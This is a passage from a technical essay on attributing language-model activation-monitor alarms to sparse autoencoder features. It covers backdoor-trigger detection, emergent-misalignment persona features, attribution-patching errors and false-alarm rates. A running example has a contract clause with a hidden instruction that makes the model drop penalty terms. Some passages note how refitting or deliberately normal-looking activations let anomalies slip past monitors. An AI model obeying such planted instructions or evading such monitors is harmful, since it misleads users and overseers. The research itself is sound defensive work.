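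Rateike and colleagues tested the scan on true and false statements about cities, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya". Each test set had 800 statements, 80 of them false. At layer 20 of OPT, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, the scan found 61 percent of the false statements, and 45 percent of the statements it flagged were false. A classifier trained on labelled statements about other topics found 74 percent of the false statements, but only 33 percent of the statements it flagged were false.

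The researchers knew which statements were false, but not which units encode falsehood. At layer 24, a single scan returned about 600 units when a tenth of the statements were false, and about 300 when half were. For toxic text, it returned about two thirds of the layer's units. These lists are too long for an investigator to check each unit.

The lists were fairly stable. When at least half of the statements were false, most units were listed for nine or ten of the ten random test sets, or for none. But stability doesn't identify a source. If ten units all follow an eleventh, they will be listed as reliably as the eleventh, and the score will count them as ten separate pieces of evidence. The researchers suggest retraining only the listed units to reduce bias, but they did not test whether those would be the right units to retrain.

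The same search could run on SAE features, with a day's alarms as the batch. It might find thirty contracts that share an unusual group of features, and an investigator could then examine those contracts together.

### Monitoring the directions that fine-tuning changed

An operator who worries about behaviour added by fine-tuning can choose the directions before any alarm occurs. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and split the difference into simple parts:

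ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u, with strength σ. Fine-tuning changed the layer's output most along the directions u with the largest strengths. The method takes the top 20 of these directions from each of two weight matrices in a layer.

It then records the highest and lowest cosine between each direction and the activations in ordinary conversations. If a token in a new conversation falls outside that range, the monitor raises an alarm identifying the token, layer and direction. There is no total score to divide, so the three contribution formulas aren't needed.

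Among n ordinary conversations, the newest is equally likely to hold any rank on a given direction, so it sets a new high with probability 1/n and a new low with probability 1/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. In a 32-layer model, the method skips the last three layers and monitors 1,160 directions, so the bound is about 5 percent after 45,000 conversations. The rates Zhong and Raghunathan measured were below 1 percent.

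The researchers tested nine combinations of a planted trigger and a training method. In eight, the monitor flagged at least 93 percent of the replies to prompts with the trigger. In the ninth, it flagged 67 percent. The researchers suspected that this model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations and had widened the normal ranges. With rarer trigger words, the share of prompts flagged before the model replied rose from 27 to 53 percent, but the share of replies flagged rose only to 70 percent, so the common words can explain only part of the problem.

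The researchers knew the trigger in every test, but nobody knew which activation direction it should affect. A detection counted as a success if any monitored direction went out of range, even if that direction was unrelated to the trigger. The best evidence about a particular direction comes from a model trained to obey harmful requests when a trigger is present. One direction from layer 4 separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Directions built from contrasting pairs of sentences could separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but could not reliably detect the trigger.

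To name the directions, the researchers ran a million conversations through three public models. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest. Some summaries were specific, such as one about maths problems where the assistant's solution begins with "Understand the problem". But between 47 and 67 percent contained the word "multilingual", which would help an investigator very little.

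Two checks on the names had mixed results. Qwen had 26 directions whose names mentioned emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama two. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in half of its replies, as expected from the names. OLMo used them in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent, a difference not expected from the names. The second check used OLMo's public training data. Three directions related to requests for image prompts, which made up about 0.1 percent of the data, but none related to political content, which made up 2 to 4 percent. The researchers point out that a topic can be common in the data without changing the model's behaviour.

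Like functional attribution, this monitor might miss the contract, because obeying clause 14 may need nothing beyond the model's ordinary ability to follow instructions.

### Known changes to a text

Some experiments on language models do start from a change that the researchers made themselves. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model and its SAEs on children's stories without typos, then put typos into a chosen share of the words. With a typo in every word, the model activated nearly 30 percent more features. Their anomaly score adds the scaled reconstruction error to a sum with one term per feature:

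z₁ log((1 − p₁)/p₁) + z₂ log((1 − p₂)/p₂) + …

where z is a feature's strength and p is the share of training examples on which it is active. The logarithm keeps rare features from dominating, as they did in the score that ignores correlations. A feature that is active once in 10,000 examples has twice the weight of one that is active once in 100, instead of about a hundred times the weight.

Typos are a poor test of whether the largest terms correctly explain an anomaly. Neither the model nor its SAEs had ever processed a typo, so the dictionary probably has no feature for one. The experiment measures how many extra features appear when the right one is missing.

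Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, come closer to testing whether an attribution finds the right features. They trained a simple classifier to judge the sentiment of film reviews from 32,768 SAE features in GPT-2 Small. They then used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to divide the classifier's output among the features. For this classifier, a feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

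Researchers edited sentences in two ways, either adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleting a sentence's only sentiment word. They compared the features before and after each edit to see which had changed. For additions, the attribution shares distinguished changed features from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.792. For deletions, the AUROC was 0.520, barely better than guessing, although GPT-2's predictions shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" in the expected direction in 77 percent of cases.

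Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another reason is that the formula gives almost no share to a feature that is close to its average. Most features are inactive on most sentences, so a feature that a deletion switches off usually ends up close to its average.

The study attributes a sentiment judgement rather than an anomaly score, so its figures may not apply to anomaly alarms. Three attribution methods often ranked features similarly, but their rankings matched poorly with the effects of editing those features, which shows that agreement between methods is weak evidence. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also distinguishes a feature's rank from the effect of editing it.

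### A direct test for language models

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published the equivalent of Alcala and Qin's count for anomaly scores in a language model. Chen and colleagues built one of their scores as a sum over features. On GPT-oss-20B, leaving out the less common features raised that score's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.90, so the choice of features matters for detection. But an AUROC is calculated over many replies, so it can't show whether the largest terms in the score of a single flagged reply belong to the right features.

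A direct test would take activations from trusted inputs and add a known amount of one feature:

x′ = x + avⱼ

where vⱼ is the feature's direction and a is the size of the shift. Each attribution method would then rank the features, and the experimenter would count how often feature j came first or among the top ten. The next step would be to shift two features at once and count how often a method found both. Some shifts should go downwards, since the deletion results suggest that missing features are the hardest to find. The test would be cheap, because the anomaly score depends only on the activation at the monitored layer and the rest of the model doesn't have to run.

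Testing RBC with single planted shifts would probably make it look better than it is. In the law firm's monitor, d² has to rise from about 4,100 to 5,000 to set off an alarm, so a shift along one direction has to be about 30 standard deviations. That is close to the case Alcala and Qin's theorem covers, a single very large fault. Suppose smearing gives a rival feature 81 percent of the planted feature's RBC. The planted feature then stands at about 30 standard deviations and the rival at about 27. If activations vary normally, that gap is more than six times its usual random variation, so RBC would almost never rank the rival higher.

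Shifting two features at once would be a harder test. Suppose the experimenter shifts two unrelated features, "Portuguese text" and "legal terms", by 22 standard deviations each. Each gets an RBC of about 484. If the dictionary also contains "Portuguese legal text", with a direction halfway between them, that feature gets about 968 and ranks first. This would be an error under a strict count, although an investigator would find the name just as useful. The experimenter has to decide beforehand whether such a feature counts as correct.

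The comparison should include a ranking of features by their own deviations, since that simple method beat all three formulas overall when two sensors failed. It should also cover several layers, because Karmacharya and colleagues found that corrupted images stood out most in earlier layers, while some kinds of unfamiliar image stood out most in the last one.

Adding vⱼ to an activation assumes that the model uses the same direction as the dictionary. A second version of the test would therefore change the text instead, for example by inserting a note to automated readers into trusted contracts. The experimenter would choose in advance which features ought to respond, using similar notes from other documents. The original contract must not serve as the definition of normal, because the attribution could then just repeat the change it is supposed to discover, a problem that Xie and Al-Moubayed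 identified and avoided. If a method recovered the planted directions but not the planted notes, the fault would probably lie in the dictionary rather than in the formula that divides the score.

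## Does the anomalous feature cause the anomalous behaviour?

An attribution can correctly identify the features that set off an alarm without explaining what the model wrote. In the law firm's contract, the "Portuguese text" feature might be 20 standard deviations above its trusted average but have nothing to do with the missing penalty terms, while "instructions addressed to an AI" might be only 5 above and account for the whole omission.

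A failure can also come from features that are all within their usual ranges. Suppose the model's tendency to drop a passage is the product of two feature strengths, one for requests to omit text and one for text that the model treats as a command. If each is 2 standard deviations above average, a fairly ordinary level, the product is 4. Resetting either feature to its average of 0 removes all 4, so the two effects measured separately sum to 8. Like reconstruction-based contributions, the effects of resetting individual features don't have to add up to the total.

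In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a feature's response correlates with its effect in a model that plans a car's path from a camera image. They edited images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded how many standard deviations each SAE feature moved. Then they turned up the most responsive features one at a time and measured the change in braking. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in its effect. The signs matched in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent by chance. The correlation might be higher over all features, since the researchers tested only those that had responded most.

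No amount of trusted data would close this gap, because two models could compute the same activations and outputs on every trusted input and still respond differently to a change in a direction in which trusted activations never vary. Anomalies are often changes of this kind. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves that no score computed only from recorded activations and outputs can determine the effect of such a change. In one simple example from the paper, two features are always equal and the output depends only on the second, so the first predicts the output perfectly even though changing it does not affect the output.

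### Patching, ablation and steering

To measure an effect, researchers change an activation and rerun the rest of the model. In activation patching, the new value comes from another input, such as the same contract without clause 14. If a is the original activation, a + δ is the replacement, and M is a number read from the output, the effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Ablation replaces the activation, or one feature's part of it, with zero or an average. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction.

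Every patch needs its own run through the later layers, so testing 16,384 features takes 16,384 runs. Attribution patching, the method behind some of Johnston and colleagues' detectors, estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation, as g · δ, where g is the gradient of M at the original activation. This assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the replacement. Suppose the probability that the model leaves out the penalty terms is

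p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with x = 2z − 4

where z is the instruction feature's strength in standard deviations above average. At z = 5, p is 99.8 percent, and at z = 0 it is 1.8 percent, so resetting the feature lowers p by 98 percentage points. But the curve is almost flat at z = 5. Its slope there is 0.0049, and multiplying by 5 gives an estimated drop of only 2.5 points. An investigator who relied on the estimate would dismiss the feature that caused the omission. Dividing the path from 5 to 0 into five equal steps, and using the slope in the middle of each, gives the correct 98 points.

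### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the estimate as

½δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where H describes how fast the gradient changes. They divide the size of the first term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score, on which high values are bad. In the example the score is about 5. In one model, flagging every estimate with a score above 0.3 caught 89 percent of those that were wrong by more than half, though only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were that far off.

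Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate. Adding the ½δᵀHδ term usually helped, but not when the curve bends too much. In the example, the term raises the estimated drop from 2.5 points to only 15. On one task, this correction increased the error from 22 to 47 percent, and the researchers had to apply it in five smaller steps to reduce the error to 18 percent.

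The errors came mainly from how later layers responded. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses one such response in attention, where each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens. If clause 14 has a weight of 0.001, its underlying score has to rise by about 7 before the weight becomes large, and the gradient at the starting point barely reflects this.

An operator who runs the same task repeatedly can learn some of these errors in advance. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 in which four components accounted for 80 percent of the error. Each component's error tended to be similar from one prompt to the next. On a fact-completion task, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent.

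Both studies mostly examined attention heads and neurons. For SAE features, the best evidence comes from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, which compared the predicted and actual effects of ablating single features in four models. When ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases. Predictions based on the correlation between a feature and the output were right in 17 to 35 percent. These figures are below half partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave the word "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't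 show how common such misrankings are.

The gradient was nearly exact for small amounts of steering. It still had the right sign for almost every feature when the researchers steered by the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that amount, it was wrong by more than half for most features. The gradient may therefore be unreliable for anomalies, because resetting a feature that is 20 standard deviations out requires a very large change.

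It also matters which model's output is used to compute the gradient. Xie and Al-Moubayed attributed the output of separate sentiment classifiers, not GPT-2's own. The sizes of the attributions correlated with the effects of steering GPT-2 at only 0.26 for one classifier and 0.28 for the other, and their signs were not significantly related to the direction of those effects.

### Why steering is weaker evidence than ablation

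Ablation tests whether a feature contributed to a particular reply, while steering tests whether the feature can change replies at all, which is easier to show but less useful to an investigator. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrated the difference in a small artificial model whose true properties were known. The model stored some pairs of properties along the same line, in opposite directions. For five pairs, the autoencoder had a feature that was active for one property and never for the other, so monitoring that feature would not have detected the second property. Ablating the feature when the second property was present had no effect, but steering backwards along the feature's direction strongly changed the output for that property.

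Real features also tend to be better at one role than the other. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make particular words more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, few features scored highly as both. A feature that was active on the word "primary" had almost no effect until the researchers turned it up so far that the model began repeating "school". Input features were concentrated in the early layers and output features in the last third, so an alarm would be better placed in an early layer to find a hidden instruction, and in a late layer to find what the model is about to write.

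The same feature can have different effects on different inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect on the output. An investigator therefore has to test the feature on the flagged input rather than rely on a list of features that have steered the model before.

### OpenAI's persona features

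The best-known search for features behind a model's misbehaviour started from unusual activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in a single area, such as health or car maintenance. The model then also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. For example, when asked how to make money quickly, it might suggest counterfeit goods.

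The researchers compared the average strength of 2.1 million SAE features before and after this training, and numbered the features by how much they had increased. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment. The strongest, feature 10, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering with it raised the original model's misalignment score from 0 to 57 percent. Steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment.

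The other nine were numbers 89, 31, 55, 340, 274, 401, 249, 269 and 573. Testing only the ten largest increases would have found the strongest feature and missed the rest, several of which represented kinds of sarcasm. It's unknown how many influential features were outside the top 1,000, because steering with all 2.1 million would have taken too much compute.

Features that had become weaker mattered as well. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes the same search among the 1,000 largest decreases. The feature whose activation had fallen most was strongly active at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought every misaligned model's score below 1 percent, a stronger effect than any other feature in the search had. Many of the best features for restoring good behaviour did little harm when the researchers suppressed them in the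 original model, so the effect of restoring a feature doesn't predict the effect of suppressing it.

Ablation can't test the effect of a missing feature, because there is nothing to remove. The investigator has to restore the feature instead. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) describes an image classifier that confidently labelled unfamiliar images even though the features that normally accompany those labels were barely active.

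### Comparing a bad reply with a good one

In December 2025, two of the same researchers published *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), which replaced the first step of the search for two reasons. The features that change most between models don't necessarily cause the behaviour, so a shortlist based on change may leave out the ones that do. The comparison also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

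Their new method needs only the misbehaving model. They gave it the same prompt several times and collected pairs of replies, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. For each reply, they scored every feature i at every token of the prompt:

attributionᵢ = −(g · dᵢ)((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the reply's loss. The loss is high when the reply is improbable. A positive attribution means resetting the feature to its average would make the reply less likely. They averaged each reply's attribution over its tokens, subtracted the good reply's attribution from the bad one's, and averaged the differences over many pairs.

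The subtraction removes influences that the two replies share. If the "Portuguese text" feature makes a complete summary and an incomplete one more likely by the same amount, the difference between its two attributions is zero. Subtraction can also remove the error caused by the flat curve. If the two summaries are the only possible replies, the instruction feature has an attribution of 0.02 for the incomplete summary and −9.98 for the complete one. The difference is 10, which is exactly how much resetting the feature lowers x, the log-odds of the omission. This works because x is linear in z. Subtraction would not remove the error if the flat part of the curve were inside the network instead of at its output.

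Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on two models. One was trained to give inaccurate health information (35 pairs of replies), and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs inappropriately (148 pairs). For each model, they took the 100 features with the largest differences and steered with each one, suppressing it in the misbehaving model and turning it up in a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the replies. Compared with the 100 features chosen by change in activation, more of these features could steer the models, and their average effect was larger.

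One feature ranked first in both cases. Steering with it also had the largest effect in both, increasing misalignment by 53 percent and inappropriate endorsement by 40 percent. The texts that activated it most were political arguments, but steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory replies, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. An investigator with only a label based on those texts might have concluded that the alarm was about politics.

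In the contract example, the investigator could ask the model for the summary 50 times and compare the versions that include the penalty terms with those that don't. If the model always left the terms out, there would be nothing to compare. The investigator could then write a complete summary by hand, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing think the method works best on replies the model produced itself. The investigator also has to know what is wrong with the reply, which an anomaly alarm doesn't show.

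### Does HalluSAE find causes?

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, combine unusualness and effect to detect false answers. They measure the squared distance between an input's SAE features and the average features of truthful answers, and use it to choose the layers where false answers diverge most. In Gemma 2 9B these were layers 23 to 35. Within those layers, they rank features by

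Cᵢ = sᵢ dᵢ · (w_wrong − w_correct)

where sᵢ is the feature's strength and each w is the direction that the model's final step associates with an answer. A feature scores highly if it points towards the wrong answer and away from the correct one. A classifier trained on the top 100 features reached an AUROC of 0.93 on questions like those in its training data and 0.80 on a different set.

The paper calls these features "mechanistically responsible" for errors, but its experiments don't establish that, because none of them ablated or steered the features. The paper's "ablations" are changes to the detector, such as using other layers or choosing features at random. Random features from the same layers gave an AUROC of 0.68 on the different set of questions, so the ranking does find informative features, but a feature can be informative about errors without causing them.

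Unlike a plain anomaly score, the formula involves the output, but it covers only a feature's direct path to that output. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so 18 more layers process a feature from layer 23 before the model chooses a word, and they could amplify, cancel or reverse its effect. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between the distances and the attributions across the 13 chosen layers. Both quantities grow with feature strength, so they could rise together whether or not the features cause the errors. Ablating the top 100 features and counting how many answers became correct would be a direct test.

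### Reporting unusualness and effect together

An effect ranking can't replace an anomaly ranking either. Features for legal terms probably influence every contract summary, so they would rank highly on every alarm, and on every normal reply too. A more useful report would give both numbers for each feature. To continue the example, suppose a third feature, "requests for brevity", also contributes to the omission, so that x = 2z + b − 5, where b is that feature's strength and equals 1 on the flagged contract:

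| Feature | Standard deviations above trusted average | Fall in log-odds of omission when reset |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese text | 20 | 0 |
| Instructions addressed to an AI | 5 | 10 |
| Requests for brevity | 1 | 1 |

The investigator would start with the second row. The first row is a reason to consider adding Portuguese contracts to the trusted set, and the third is part of how the model normally summarises. Multiplying the columns into a single score would also rank the instruction feature first, but it would hide whether a feature is very unusual with a small effect or ordinary with a large one. Those two cases need different responses.

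The persona searches give a rough test of whether unusualness is worth keeping as a column. If a feature's rank within the top 1,000 were unrelated to its effect, about one of the ten most effective features should fall in the top 100. Four did among the increases, and they were the four strongest, while three did among the decreases. So unusualness somewhat predicts effect, but a shortlist of the top 100 would have missed 13 of the 20 most effective features. These rankings also averaged over many prompts. The ranking for a single flagged reply would be noisier, and nobody appears to have tested the combined report on individual alarms.

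The table can miss the cause if two features are interchangeable. Suppose "instructions addressed to an AI" and "requests to omit text" are both active, and either is enough to cause the omission. If only one is reset, the other still causes the omission, so the table would show an effect of zero for both. The investigator would have to reset them together, and could use the anomaly ranking to choose which groups to try.

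A reset can also create an anomaly. For example, the features for legal terms and clause numbers have a correlation of 0.9. An ordinary contract might have them at 3 and 2.7, which gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9. Resetting legal terms to 0 raises the distance to 38, because clause numbers rarely appear without legal terms. If the summary then changes, the model may only be reacting to a combination it doesn't normally process. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their steering results with the effects of random features, and an investigator could make the same comparison for resets.

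When the anomaly is a combination of ordinary features, the effect of resetting one of them can be compared with the range of that effect on trusted inputs. In the example where the pressure to omit text was the product of two features' strengths, suppose that in trusted contracts the second feature is near 0 whenever the first is at 2. Resetting the first feature then changes almost nothing in trusted contracts but lowers the pressure by 4 in the flagged one, so its effect is anomalous even though its strength is ordinary.

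### From the feature to the cause

Process engineers have the same problem because their PCA models capture correlation, not causation. Contributions therefore narrow the search for a cause but don't complete the diagnosis. Even newer methods for dividing up an outlier's score rely on causal knowledge to find its source. For example, *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) adds up contributions along a path from the outlier back to normal data, and derives one of its attribution rules from the system's causal structure.

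It is much easier to test a suspected cause in a language model than in a plant, where an engineer can't safely close a suspect valve just to see whether the reactor overheats. As long as the operator has kept the input, the investigator of a model can rerun the same contract as often as necessary, changing one thing each time.

Patching can show that the instruction feature led to the omission, but not what activated the feature. To test that, the investigator can delete clause 14 and ask for the summary again. If the penalty terms return, and deleting other clauses of similar length doesn't bring them back, the sentence in clause 14 is very probably the cause. This test doesn't require an autoencoder, but in a forty-page contract the feature is useful mainly for showing which clause to delete first.

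## What does it take to use feature attributions on live traffic?

An investigator can delete a clause and ask for the summary again in a few minutes, which is practical for one alarm but not for thousands a day.

### Nine real alarms among ten thousand

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 10 are true anomalies. A detector that catches 90 percent of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would find 9 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take more than a hundred people working eight hours each. Chen and colleagues' safe-data detectors performed worse than this hypothetical one.

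A stricter limit helps only so much. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 9 in a million while the detector still caught 9 anomalies. An operator with a trusted set of 200,000 examples would expect fewer than two of them to exceed such a limit, and so would almost be guessing where to set it.

Companies that monitor for known harms usually add a second stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes a classifier that uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the first classifier can flag more traffic without annoying users. Together with newer models and other optimisations, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses two thresholds. Requests that score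 below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies the rest. The language model handled fewer than 10 percent of requests, and the cascade still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

The second stage in these systems has a policy to check against, but an anomaly alarm doesn't come with one. The operator could use the feature names to decide what to check instead. For example, if an alarm lists "instructions addressed to an AI", the operator can have a second model check whether the contract contains such an instruction and whether the reply obeyed it. If this check kept 8 of the 9 real alarms and 1 percent of the false ones, people would have about 108 alarms to read. The check would fail whenever the alarm listed the wrong features.

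The choice of limit also depends on how bad a missed anomaly is. The Google team weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are rare. With 10 attacks in a million requests, that weighting still makes one missed attack as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

### Sixty-six features out of range by chance

The same arithmetic applies within a single activation. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features, each with a limit that 99.9 percent of trusted activations stay within. On an ordinary activation, about 66 features will exceed their limits by chance on average, whether or not the features are correlated. Over a 500-token reply, this will happen about 33,000 times. The number is somewhat lower for raw feature strengths, because many features are active on fewer than one activation in a thousand. These features have a limit of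 zero, so they exceed it only when they are active.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any accidental entry to at most 5 percent, the operator must set each feature's limit so that trusted activations exceed it less than once in 1.3 million. If feature strengths followed a normal distribution, this would raise the limit from 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations. But most features are zero most of the time, so their strengths usually don't follow one, and the operator has to estimate the limit from data. A trusted set of 200,000 activations is too small for this. Even when a feature exceeds its highest trusted value, the operator can conclude only that such a value is rarer than about one in 200,000, so no feature could ever pass the corrected test.

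The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it tolerates a small share of accidental entries. It gives each feature a p-value, the share of trusted activations on which the feature was at least as strong, counting the new activation as one of them. It then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and reports the top *k* features, where *k* is the largest number for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/65,536

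and q is the tolerated share, for example 10 percent. With 200,000 trusted activations, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.000005. One record-breaking feature isn't enough to meet the condition, but four are. A real anomaly that affects only one feature would therefore never appear on the list. The procedure's guarantee also depends on how the features are correlated.

Another option is to test fewer features. In *Safe-SAIL* (2026), Weng, Zheng and colleagues identified and described 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in a small Qwen model. With a 99.9 percent limit on each feature, only about two would exceed their limits by chance, and a Bonferroni correction would need about 35,000 trusted activations instead of 1.3 million. But somebody has to choose the features in advance, and the Safe-SAIL list has no category for instructions hidden in contracts.

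None of these corrections addresses smearing, which can push a healthy variable over its limit for reasons other than chance.

### Grouping alarms that share features

Investigators can save time by reviewing similar alarms together. Among 10,000 false alarms, a feature that exceeds its limit once in a thousand activations will appear in about 10. If a "Portuguese text" feature appears in 400, the traffic has probably changed, and one decision might deal with all 400.

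Nine real alarms that share a single feature are much harder to find. They raise that feature's count from about 10 to about 19, but in a dictionary of 65,536 features, roughly 470 would reach 19 by chance. Nine alarms that share two features stand out, because two unrelated features exceed their limits together only once in a million activations. The expected number of alarms with both is 0.01, so nine would be very unlikely to occur by chance, even with 2.1 billion pairs to check.

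Many features are related, however. Features for legal terms and clause numbers, for example, will often be high together, and pairs like this will produce large groups of harmless alarms. The operator therefore has to compare each pair's count with its usual count in alarms that investigators have already dismissed.

Dismissing a whole group is risky, because one of the 400 Portuguese contracts may also contain the instruction in clause 14. The operator could reset the Portuguese feature in every contract, recompute the scores, and dismiss only the contracts that fall back under the limit, but this would probably dismiss the contract with the instruction too. A feature that is 5 standard deviations above average adds only about 25 to a squared distance of several thousand. A separate test of a short list of worrying features could catch that contract, since 5 standard deviations is well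 above the limit for such a short list.

### When the traffic changes

A limit that gives 1 percent false alarms on one kind of traffic can give a very different rate on another. Alfano and colleagues set the limits for their cyber-misuse classifier so that it flagged at most 5 percent of harmless validation sessions, then kept those limits for other data:

| Source of harmless sessions | Flagged (percent) |
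|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56 |
| Synthetic test campaign | 2.48 |
| Deployment data | 6.93 |
| Conversations from the vendor Handshake | 9.64 |
| Sessions from the attack-testing company Gray Swan | 19.30 |

The last figure is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly 9 points. Even so, a million harmless sessions could produce from 5,600 to nearly 200,000 alarms, depending on who the users are.

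Longer sessions are also more likely to raise a false alarm. If each token had an independent false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a session of 20,000 tokens would have an 18 percent chance of raising at least one. Alfano and colleagues' test sessions had a median length of about 19,000 tokens. The team set its limits by the share of sessions flagged, since a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

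Such changes affect an anomaly detector even more. Suppose a new customer's Portuguese contracts make up 5 percent of the traffic, and all of them exceed the limit. The alarm rate rises from 1 to about 6 percent, or from 10,000 to 60,000 alarms a day. A feature list would at least show quickly what the extra alarms have in common.

Updating the model changes its activations, so the trusted average, the covariance matrix and the autoencoder may all be out of date. The operator can refit all three by running the old trusted inputs through the new model, but must again assume that the model behaves normally on those inputs.

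### Refitting without absorbing the anomaly

An operator who refits the trusted set on recent traffic risks teaching the monitor that an anomaly is normal. The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the anomalous activations all differ from normal in the same way. Let D² be the amount that the anomaly adds to the squared Mahalanobis distance before refitting, and let ε be its share of the new data. After refitting, it adds

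(1 − ε)²D² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)D²)

The law firm's monitor raises an alarm at a D² of about 900. If it is refitted on new examples and 10 in a million of them are anomalous, an anomaly that scored 900 falls only to 892. If one in a thousand is anomalous, the score falls to 473, too low to raise an alarm, and at one in a hundred it falls to 89. Very rare anomalies therefore do little harm to a refitted Mahalanobis detector. The danger is an anomaly that becomes common before anyone notices it, such as a new habit that the model shows in 1 percent of its replies. A count of new features is far more fragile, since a single anomalous example in the new data can defeat it.

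Leaving flagged requests out of the new data creates a different problem. If the operator again sets the limit at the 99th percentile of the remaining requests, the limit drops with each refit. After ten refits, the monitor would flag more than 10 percent of ordinary traffic, even if the traffic had not changed.

As a compromise, the operator can review a random sample of the flagged requests and add the harmless ones to the trusted set, weighted to represent the flagged requests that nobody read. The operator can also compare the old and new trusted sets feature by feature before switching. A rise in "Portuguese text" would be easy to accept after gaining a Portuguese customer, but a rise in "instructions addressed to an AI" would be a reason to read some contracts first. Storing confirmed anomalies also lets the operator check that the refitted monitor still flags them.

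Refitting isn't the only way to lose an anomaly, since activations can look normal to a monitor because somebody has deliberately made them so.

### Which layers and which tokens?

Which layer to monitor depends on what the monitor is for. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared classifiers on a version of GPT-4o and got the best results about three quarters of the way through the model. Alfano and colleagues tried three layers and used labelled validation data to choose between them. An operator looking for unknown anomalies has no such data, so can't choose a layer this way. Monitoring ten layers avoids having to pick one, but with a dictionary of 65,536 features at each layer, the 66 accidental entries per layer add up to 660.

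Choosing tokens is harder, especially in long prompts. The Google team hid attacks in prompts filled with computer code, some close to a million tokens long. A linear classifier that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 99 percent of these attacks, because a few suspicious tokens hardly change the average. A classifier that used the highest-scoring tokens missed none but flagged 44 percent of harmless long prompts. The team's preferred design averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0 percent of the attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless prompts. An investigator can also start reading at the highest-scoring window.

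For SAE features, taking each feature's highest strength over the text works well. Tillman and Mossing found that this was crucial to their SAE-based classifiers but made classifiers on raw activations worse, probably because a feature's maximum indicates whether a property occurs anywhere in the text, whereas each number in a raw activation mixes many properties. The law firm's monitor examines only the last token of the reply, so it might miss an instruction feature that was active only in clause 14. If it recorded maximums instead, the operator would have to set the limits using contracts of similar length, because a longer contract has more chances to produce a high value.

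### The cost of running an autoencoder on everything

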